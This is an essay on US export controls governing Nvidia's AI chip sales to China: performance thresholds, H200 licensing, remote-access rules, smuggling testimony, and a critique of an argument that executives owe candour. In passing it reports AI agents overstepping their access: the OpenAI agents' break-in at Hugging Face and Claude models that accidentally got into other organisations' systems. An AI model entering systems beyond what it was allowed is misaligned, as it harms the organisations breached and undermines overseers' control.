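The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces, govern which chips Nvidia may sell in China. They do not depend on an agreement with Beijing. An exporter's duties under them depend on the chip, the buyer, the buyer's purpose and what the exporter knows about it.

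### From the chip to the seller's knowledge

The Bureau grades an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is high enough to require a licence for export to China, but below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. Its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second is also below the limit of 6,500. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips are over the TPP limit, so the Bureau's default is to refuse licences to export them there.

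A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever that company is located. Exporters must also check the Entity List, which names organisations they can't supply without special permission.

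Some purposes are prohibited even when the buyer appears reputable. They include nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military uses, and military intelligence, but finding zero-days is not listed.

Sellers often can't be sure what a buyer intends, so the regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. The law firm Hughes Hubbard expected more cases of this kind, as the title of its *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* suggests. Even without such knowledge, a company that mistakenly ships a controlled chip without the required licence can face a civil penalty, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

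According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a note from the law firm Wiley, sellers are also expected to find out whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips and to look more closely at those that can. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 6,900 H200s, at about 1,450 watts each including the surrounding equipment.

### The May 2025 guidance on training

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) comes closest to addressing Patel's worry. It warned that a company may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider that will train AI models for Chinese companies, even if the provider is in another country. Someone who passes on chips they already have may also need a licence, as may Americans who help with the training.

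But the requirement applies only if the company knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It would probably not cover a buyer that lawfully acquires chips and later trains a Mythos-class model. Such a model has many ordinary uses, including writing software and fixing its flaws, and the seller may have had no reason to expect any other use.

The Bureau has licensed H200 sales to Chinese companies, so it evidently does not treat a general suspicion about China as knowledge about a particular customer. This answers the possible objection that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so there is always a high probability that a good hacking model will reach them.

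The guidance has two further gaps. The regulations define a military-intelligence user as an intelligence organisation of the armed forces, which seems to leave out the Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency. However, a separate definition of "military end user" includes civilian intelligence agencies, and the Bureau used both definitions in its H200 rule. The listed activities also cover only training, not running copies of a finished model.

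The Bureau can add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model that could support such uses, even if the company broke no rule. This would cut off future supplies but leave the company with the chips it already had.

### Nvidia's sales to China since 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Washington tightened its limits in October 2023. It had far less computing power than an H100 but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

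That deal was legally awkward, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also brought in little money. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The fee is, at least in form, a tax on imports. Every shipment must be tested in an American laboratory, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the country for testing.

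Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2026, Nvidia must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American chips;
- the total computing power of the H200s it sends to China will not exceed half of what it has supplied to American customers in H200s;
- the buyer screens its own customers and has adequate physical security;
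- no military or intelligence user will get the chips or remote access to them.

The supply conditions at least partly meet the complaint that a chip sold to China is one an American company has to do without, but they do little about hacking. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy much as Huang would have, saying in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

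Beijing moved more slowly. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing wanted most of them kept outside the mainland.

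This fits badly with the American rule, which offers case-by-case review only for customers in China or Macau. The Bureau presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, may be one of the few places that satisfy both governments.

Nvidia nevertheless sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At around $27,000 each, that would be nearly 90,000 chips, enough to add about 3% to China's computing power. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She did not say why or for how long, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

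By early December, Nvidia could still apply for licences but had announced no new shipments. When its chief executive returned, the company was no longer supplying the market he had spent years arguing for.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to the Wiley note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and cites an export lawyer who thought the training might have happened in data centres abroad.

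The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this route. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H200 ≈ 760 H200s

That is low enough to obstruct training. Repeating Kimi K3's main training run on 760 H200s at 40% of their peak speed would take about 15 months, based on Cunningham's estimate of the run's size. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the guess for Mythos Preview, would take more than 50 years.

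The limit is much less of an obstacle to running a finished model than to training one, because a few hundred chips can support many hacking agents, and the July attack on Taiwan's government used at most eight. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. A customer might therefore rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would work for running copies of a large model, though very poorly for training one, and officials might well treat it as evasion.

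If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after receiving its chips, the rule also requires it to get a licence for that, whether or not it was part of the original sale. Centres already doing so have 90 days to get one. The seller's duty still depends on what it knew at the time of the sale.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would go further than the Commerce Department has. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. That same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the legal basis for controlling rented computing power. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December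 2025. The Bureau's H200 conditions have a similar aim.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to tell the government if they learned that chips had gone astray. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a server in a known place:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

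Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. Timing the response could reveal that a chip sold to Singapore was no longer there, but not who was renting it or what the model running on it could do.

Any of these bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

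### Following one sale through the rules

Suppose the Bureau lets Nvidia sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The company rents them to a private laboratory, which trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding zero-days.

Nvidia would have needed to give the Bureau a list of intended remote users in China, so it would probably have known the laboratory's name. It would also have needed assurances from the cloud company about how that company screens customers. Nvidia would not have had to ask how capable the laboratory's model might become, which the laboratory itself might not have known.

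| What happens | Nvidia's legal position |
|---|---|
| Before delivery, Nvidia learns that an army intelligence unit will use the model | It must stop the sale |
| After delivery, the laboratory finds that its model can write exploits | No duty to act |
| The laboratory sells some zero-days to the Ministry of State Security | Probably no duty to act, provided the ministry never used the chips or the model |
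| The laboratory gives the ministry access to the model | This breaks a licence condition, and once Nvidia knows, it can't go on selling to or servicing the system |
| The laboratory publishes the model's weights | This appears to break a licence condition, with the same result |

The row about selling zero-days may be the most troubling. The conditions cover the chips, the model's weights and remote access to the model, but they do not mention the model's output, and a government can use a zero-day without access to the model that found it.

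The row about publishing weights is awkward for Huang, who was counting on open-weight models to spread American technology. When a cloud company rents out licensed chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, the same restriction applies to publishing the weights. It would not apply to a laboratory that bought the chips for its own use and did not rent them out.

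Nvidia's legal duty therefore mostly ends when it delivers the chips, provided it was honest in its application and did not ignore warning signs. It has to act again if it learns of a violation while it is still supplying or servicing the buyer. It does not legally have to monitor how the chips are used, or take them back because a customer's model has become dangerous. The cloud company and the laboratory have also made promises, but American officials would find it hard to inspect a data centre in Shanghai.

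There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Nvidia can't see most of what its customers compute, and the government approved the sale knowing it would add to China's computing power. The case is weaker if Nvidia knows more than officials do about what a particular buyer could build with the chips.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Smuggling has probably brought far more computing power into China than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in by the end of 2025 is about seven times what Nvidia sold under licence in the autumn quarter.

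In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

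Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

A company can comply with the law while smugglers move its products. Nvidia's chips usually pass through server makers and other companies before they reach a data centre, and Nvidia may not know that a later buyer is lying. The senators therefore focused on what Nvidia did know, asking about its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of involvement in smuggling, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

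According to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know of any smuggling. A Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told the company. If officials warned Nvidia about a particular buyer and it kept selling without further checks, officials could argue that it ignored a high probability of smuggling. If the letters contain only general warnings, Nvidia's defence is much stronger.

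The Justice Department's statement helps Nvidia but doesn't settle the matter. To prosecute a crime, the department has to prove a wilful violation, while the Commerce Department can seek civil penalties on less evidence. The committee was also still investigating. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records its chairman, Tim Scott, saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

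Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify selling chips to China. Her accusation is not a finding, but it points to a limit of the knowledge standard. A company's public reassurances may be wrong even if it has broken no export rule.

### The White House accord

Nvidia has also made promises that go beyond the law. On 29 September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

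The White House has since given each company until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. It also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

None of the reported terms would make Nvidia responsible for what its customers do with its chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protections against "unintended system access", which seems to be a response to incidents such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nvidia also develops AI models, and the accord could make those safer. But a Chinese laboratory using Nvidia's chips has not signed the accord, and audits of Nvidia's own models will not cover the laboratory's. The January standards could conceivably include a provision for chip companies to examine their customers as well.

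In November, Nvidia turned down sales that the US government allowed. On the day Kress announced the halt in shipments to China, the company also introduced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Patel had never asked Huang whether he would turn down permitted sales. It is hard to know how much credit Nvidia deserves for the halt, since Kress gave no reason and Beijing had already been refusing most of the deliveries.

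## The War on the Rocks argument that executives owe candour

In a War on the Rocks article published on 29 May 2026, Barry argued that executives who build strategically important technology have a civic duty to say what it can do and which uses should worry the country, even when this is bad for business. He thought it was wrong that Nvidia can meet all its legal duties and still say very little in public about the dangers of selling its chips.

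Barry starts from the premise that the people who build a powerful technology understand it better than the government does. He argues that export controls therefore depend on executives telling officials and the public what they know, which he calls the "transmission function". He thinks American executives used to do this, but that Huang did not when asked about the dangers on camera. He concludes that the government should create a formal body to get such judgements on the record. He says he isn't arguing for heavier regulation of Nvidia.

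Barry, a former Army aviator, co-founded and helps run Blackbird, a venture firm that invests in defence technology and in civilian technology with military uses. The kinds of companies it funds might well benefit from closer ties between industry and the Pentagon, so he has some commercial interest in his proposal, but no obvious one in limiting Nvidia's sales.

### The Bucy report

Barry's model is J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. In the mid-1970s Bucy chaired a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the task force's report, lists six company executives among the group's 15 members, alongside officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House. It gives Bucy's title as executive vice president, while Barry calls him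 president. Gordon Moore of Intel served on the semiconductor subcommittee.

The task force concluded that know-how mattered far more than products. A country that learns to make jet engines can keep making and improving them, rather than having only the engine it bought. The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, from building a complete factory for the buyer down to exhibiting at a trade fair. It put ordinary product sales near the bottom, among the things the government could stop controlling.

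This affected the law, as Barry says. The Export Administration Act of 1979 told the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, concentrating on the same three categories as Bucy's task force: design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" manufacturing equipment, and products that come with sophisticated operating knowledge. CoCom, the body through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on Communist countries, also shifted its emphasis from products to technology in the early 1980s, according to the National Academies.

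But the task force had also wanted shorter lists and quicker approval of most product sales, and it didn't really get them. By the late 1980s the Pentagon's list of critical technologies ran to 800 pages, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989).

Barry sees the same principles in today's chip controls. The principles fit the controls on chipmaking equipment very well, since a machine that lets a factory make advanced chips is a very clear example of keystone equipment, but they fit the controls on finished chips less well. Huang could quote Bucy's report in favour of selling the H200, because the chip is a product and selling it doesn't give the buyer the knowledge to make another. His critics could reply that the Defense Science Board made an exception for products with significant military uses, and wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets the buyer do.

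The task force put little faith in buyers' promises about how they would use a product. American companies that sold large computers to Communist countries sometimes had to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the machines were used. The task force thought a buyer could still use the computers for military work without anyone noticing. It also thought that a seller who has to report its own customer has a conflict of interest and is unlikely to police that customer rigorously.

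That is awkward for Barry, because the executive he holds up as a model led a group that did not trust companies to report what their customers were doing. The task force also did not describe an industry with a strong sense of duty. It found that in three of the four industries it studied, companies' reluctance to share their secrets did not stop know-how from going abroad. Some companies had sold knowledge that their competitors considered proprietary, apparently for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

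Bucy's advice also suited companies like his own. Texas Instruments made products, so it would have benefited from a policy that freed product sales while stopping other companies from teaching foreigners how to make them. That doesn't make the advice wrong or insincere, but it suggests that executives find candour easier when it costs them little. Barry wants candour from Huang when it might cost Nvidia a market worth billions.

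### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Barry cites the sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s as an example of what happens when executives fail in this duty. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, supplied eight machines for shaping submarine propellers, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. A smoother propeller is quieter, which makes a submarine harder to find. The first four machines were two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

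Barry says that neither Bucy's report nor Toshiba's failure was "legally compelled" and that both were choices. This is misleading about Toshiba. CoCom's rules prohibited selling the Soviet Union machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes, and Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg lied to get the export approval they needed from their governments. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model, although the first machines had nine axes, and Kongsberg said its equipment was for the simpler model.

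The governments therefore already knew that such machines were dangerous, and had banned their sale. They needed a truthful export application, which the law already required, rather than an executive's explanation of what a nine-axis milling machine could do. Nvidia has the same legal duty today, but telling the truth on a licence application is a much smaller obligation than volunteering worries in an interview.

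No executive came forward with the truth either. By one account, an employee of the small trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Wrubel recounts that the Soviet Union had apparently sought better machines because the Walker spy ring in the US Navy had revealed how easily the Americans could hear its submarines.

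Nobody knows how much damage the sales did. Barry cites congressional estimates of up to $30 billion, King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion, and *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023) mentions an estimate of $8 billion for new ways of tracking submarines. Even the lowest estimate is more than 30 times the amount Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg received for the equipment, which was less than $30 million, so a seller's profit can be a poor guide to the harm a sale does.

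Barry also believes CoCom worked because executives in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands were candid with their own governments. The evidence contradicts him on at least two of these countries. The Toshiba investigations revealed that Kongsberg had been working with toolmakers in Britain, France, Italy and Germany since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets potentially dangerous equipment. Bown concludes that few NATO members properly enforced their own laws. CoCom also didn't depend much on public candour, since it met in secret and did not publish its lists.

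Governments responded to the scandal mostly by changing the law. Japan gave its trade ministry the power to restrict exports on international security grounds, according to the National Academies. In 1988 the United States passed a law that let its government ban imports from foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules and sue them for the cost of repairing American defences.

Even in the United States, officials complained about the same commercial pressure that Barry does now. Richard Perle, who had just left a senior Pentagon job, said in 1987 that "commercial greed" threatened years of work on export controls. He called competitiveness "this year's slogan masquerading as a policy", according to Multinational Monitor (1987).

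### Anthropic and OpenAI

Barry contrasts Huang with Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI, which had reached an agreement with it. Anthropic had a $200 million contract but would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies such as Huawei. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the designation in late March. The case was on appeal when Barry wrote.

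Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the phrase "any lawful purpose", which Anthropic had refused, and negotiated limits on top of it. After a senior employee resigned and hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, OpenAI revised the deal. Barry thinks both companies performed the transmission function, because both acknowledged that their products carried serious risks.

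Anthropic and OpenAI did acknowledge risks, but their negotiations with the Pentagon were mostly about limiting what their own government could do with their models. Barry wants executives to warn that government about what a foreign adversary could do. A company could do one well and the other badly. Refusing a customer is also restraint rather than candour, and Barry says he is asking Nvidia only for candour.

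Barry makes the two companies' positions sound closer than they were. American law does not prohibit fully autonomous lethal weapons, but he says it does and concludes that Anthropic's conditions added little in substance. Defense Department policy requires senior officials to review most such weapons before the military develops or uses them, and the Congressional Research Service has pointed out that the policy does not ban them.

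Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview would have been a better example. The company told the public that its own model could break into widely used software, and it later described four cases in which Claude models had accidentally got into other organisations' systems. By September 2026, Anthropic was on good enough terms with the Trump administration to sign the White House accord alongside OpenAI and Nvidia.

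However, Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe its model as dangerous, since a model that can break into anything sounds very capable. Barry partly acknowledges this when he says that Anthropic's refusals may also be good for its brand. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down the danger because it wants to sell in China. Mowshowitz treats Huang as unreliable for this reason, and a frank statement from Huang would have needed checking too.

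Government officials can do some of that checking themselves. Barry writes that the alternative to candid executives is "a regulatory regime that governs what it does not understand", but Britain's AISI and its American counterpart have tested what models can do without relying on the developers' word. The performance of Nvidia's chips is also public, and export rules already use it. Nvidia knows less than Anthropic does about whether a model can hack a bank. It does know more than the government about who its customers are, how its products reach them, what its future chips will do, and probably how well Huawei's chips compete, so its candour would be most useful on those subjects.

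### Whether Huang failed the test

Barry calls Huang's position "defensible" and accepts that leaving China would have a real cost. But he says Huang still evades the question of what the seller owes the country, which was more Barry's question than Patel's.

Some of Barry's evidence doesn't match the transcript. He treats "loser premise" as an answer about security risks, and near the end of the article he writes that Huang said the question "rested on a premise he could not acknowledge". In Patel's transcript, both remarks come from the argument about whether Nvidia would lose the Chinese market anyway.

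Barry also leaves out Huang's proposal for dialogue with China, which was Huang's direct answer when Patel asked how compute could fail to be a weapon. Even if the answer was poor, a reader of the article would not know he had given one. Barry says the closest Huang came to acknowledging the danger was "It's not good," but doesn't mention that Huang later accepted that Nvidia would be sending China compute and asked "So what?"

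Barry's claim that Huang declined to engage is too strong, but a narrower version is well supported. Patel asked Huang directly whether giving a rival more compute was a potential downside, and Huang responded with a different one. Under Barry's standard, Huang could have said yes and then explained why he thought the benefits were larger.

Barry makes one good point that Patel missed. By joining Project Glasswing, Nvidia had already accepted that models like Mythos were dangerous enough to need a joint defence. Huang's failure to mention this makes his silence look worse, because he would have conceded nothing by repeating a position his company had taken publicly. Nvidia's membership also means that the company had not been entirely silent.

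Later events gave Barry a stronger example than the interview. In December 2026, Huang told senators that he had learned in 2024 of an American investigation into whether the Singapore company Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. After he learned of the investigation, Nvidia found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, NPR reports. A month earlier, Huang had said publicly that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips.

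An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, Megaspeed denies any, and Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he could have said that the government was investigating one of Nvidia's customers, or said less. Nvidia was also well placed to have this kind of information, unlike the public.

Candour also requires interviewers to ask hard questions. ChinaTalk called John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defence, the "most unforgivable" of the podcasters who had not pressed Huang about China.

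### The proposed task force

Barry wants a new task force on AI export controls, modelled on Bucy's. Executives from chip companies and AI developers would serve on it with defence and intelligence officials, and would publicly commit to specific judgements about which technologies give an adversary which abilities. He also wants to involve foreign companies that the AI industry depends on, such as ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix. They would get better access to American computing power and capital, and a say in the rules. If they declined to take part, the US government could still impose its rules on them.

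The task force would belong to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which Hegseth created by merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board. The Defense Innovation Board dated from 2016 and had included business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It persuaded the Pentagon to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

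When the War Department (2026) announced the merger on 29 January, it said the board still had to be formally established. It promised "speed and clarity" and an end to "indecisive overlapping groups", which doesn't sound much like a long public inquiry. The board's two subcommittees cover strategic options and innovation, and the descriptions quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* do not mention export controls. By early December 2026 there was no sign that anyone had created the task force Barry wanted.

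Barry writes that a task force "compels" candour, but an advisory board has no power to make an executive attend or answer. Bucy's report was also less specific than Barry suggests. The Pentagon had asked for a list of every technology that needed protection, but the task force decided not to produce one. It studied four industries and left most of the detail to its subcommittees.

Congress, which can compel testimony, became the main place where officials questioned Huang. On 4 June, six days after Barry's article, Senator Elizabeth Warren invited him to discuss export controls and Nvidia's business in China at a public hearing (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Huang replied two days later that he was unable to attend (Nvidia, 2026).

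Huang did talk to politicians in private. In December 2025, while Nvidia was seeking permission to sell chips to China, he met Trump and, separately, Republican senators behind closed doors, according to Fortune (2025). After declining the June hearing, he had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren complained that he could not find "even an hour" for public questions.

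Private conversations could in principle do what Barry wants, since officials can act on information too sensitive to publish. But these meetings were also lobbying. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, Brown quotes a senator who did not blame Huang for pursuing his interests but would not go to him for "objective advice" on selling to China. Rivals and independent researchers can at least correct an executive who speaks in public.

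House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The committees said he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). That is about one such answer per page of the transcript.

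These numbers are limited evidence. The committees chose what to count, and they were asking about past events and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, much of which he might honestly have forgotten. Executives might be more forthcoming about what chips can do. Still, people who fear legal trouble tend to say as little as possible, and a task force that met during an investigation would have the same problem.

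### Candour, restraint and who decides

Candour is a much narrower duty than restraint. An executive who owes the country candour has to say when a sale could help an adversary, but may still make the sale if the government allows it. Barry's position is therefore fairly easy to accept, since it doesn't directly require Nvidia to give up any revenue. But Huang could also have been completely candid and still sold China just as many chips.

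Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the committee at the Senate hearing that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." He also promised to share information about smuggling with the government, but not information about what Chinese developers could do with chips they had bought legally.

There are good reasons to leave these decisions to the government. Voters can remove a president but not Nvidia's chief executive, and officials can weigh classified intelligence that he never sees. It would be worrying if a few executives decided which countries could have advanced computers. This is a good argument against expecting Nvidia to refuse sales that the government has approved after considering the risks.

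It is a weak argument against candour, because the government can only set sensible limits if it knows the facts. It is weaker still for a company that tries to change the limits. Huang spent years urging Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. A company is entitled to do that, but it can't then claim it had no part in the resulting policy. If it tells the officials deciding on a sale about the benefits, it should also tell them about the drawbacks it knows of.

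### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

Huang's main defence of the sales themselves was that China could make its own chips. If a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, refusing to sell seems to cost the seller money without protecting anybody. People use this defence in many other situations, and philosophers have discussed it.

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover separated two excuses that people often treat as one. The first is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the second is that somebody else will do it if I don't.

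Glover answered the first by imagining a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals one person's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the bowls end up just as empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which is still one lunch.

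A chip sale can look harmless in the same way. The roughly 90,000 chips that Nvidia sold China in the autumn of 2026 added about 3% to the country's computing power, and the victim of a cyberattack could never trace the attack to those chips. On Glover's view, Nvidia still has a small share of whatever harm is done with the total computing power.

The second excuse is harder to dismiss, because the outcome may really be the same. Glover didn't think people should always refuse to take part in something bad that will happen anyway, but he warned that they tend to overlook the side effects of what they do. Their example may encourage others to refuse or make it easier for others to join in.

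In a well-known example from two years earlier, Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but can take a job researching them. If George declines, someone more enthusiastic about the work will take the job. Williams thought that people who judge acts only by their results would have to tell George to accept, and that this ignores how much a person's own commitments matter. Huang's argument has a similar structure, with Huawei in the position of the more enthusiastic candidate. But a company has a weaker claim than George to have its conscience respected, so the results of the sale probably matter more in Nvidia's case.

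In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully offer the excuse that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

This describes the Cold War toolmakers quite well. Companies in several countries were willing to sell to the Soviet Union, so each could have said that another would take the order if it refused. CoCom existed partly to make that untrue, by getting all the governments to refuse together.

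Refusing a sale can be pointless if the buyer can get the goods elsewhere despite such an agreement. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get similar machines from France. CoCom blocked the sale because France had never admitted supplying them. According to Wrubel, the Soviets got the technology and the American company lost the business. American law came to allow an exception for goods readily available from other countries. The Defense Science Board had also advised officials to compare what a buyer would gain from a sale with what it would soon achieve on its own.

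So replaceability is a legitimate consideration, but a seller has to show that it applies. Nvidia's case depends on how much of a sale Huawei would really have replaced:

extra chips in China = chips sold × (1 − share that Huawei would have supplied)

The same share affects the benefit Huang promised. Nvidia takes business from Huawei only with the chips that Huawei would otherwise have supplied. The rest add to China's computing power. The table assumes that each extra chip does a certain amount of harm to the United States and each displaced Huawei chip does it some good. It shows how large that good would have to be for a sale of 100,000 chips to break even, and treats Huawei's chips as equally powerful.

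| Share Huawei would have supplied | Extra chips in China | Good per displaced chip needed to offset the harm per extra chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9 times as large |
| 25% | 75,000 | 3 times as large |
| 50% | 50,000 | equal |
| 90% | 10,000 | one-ninth as large |

Huawei already sells everything it can make, so the true figure in 2026 was probably close to the one in the table's top row, or even lower. The calculation leaves out the benefit of keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, which Nvidia's sales could do even if they took no business from Huawei. The figures would also move in Nvidia's favour if Huawei greatly increased its production.

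Huang had another version of the defence, which was that China had already passed the threshold for training a dangerous model. If that is true, extra chips can't help it reach the threshold. But nobody knows exactly where such thresholds are. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that in cases like this we should multiply the harm by the chance that our own act triggers it:

expected harm = chance that the sale crosses the threshold × harm of crossing it

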